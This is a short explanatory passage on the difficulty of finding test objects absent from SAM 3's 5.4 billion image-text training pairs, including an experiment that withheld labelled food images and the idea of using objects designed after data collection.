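Finding such an object is difficult. SAM 3's image and text networks were trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, which would take a person 171 years to check at one pair per second without a break. A program could search the texts for "dugong", but it would miss photographs whose texts don't mention the animal. Even something found in only one image in ten million would appear about 540 times, and nobody knows whether that is enough for a detector to recognise it.

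Researchers can usually withhold only the labelled part of the data. Carion and colleagues removed the food and drink images from the labelled data to see how SAM 3 adapts to a new subject. The 5.4 billion pairs probably still contained a great deal of food, so the experiment shows what happens when a subject is unlabelled rather than new to the model. Objects designed after the training data were collected make a safer test, although most share parts and materials with older ones.
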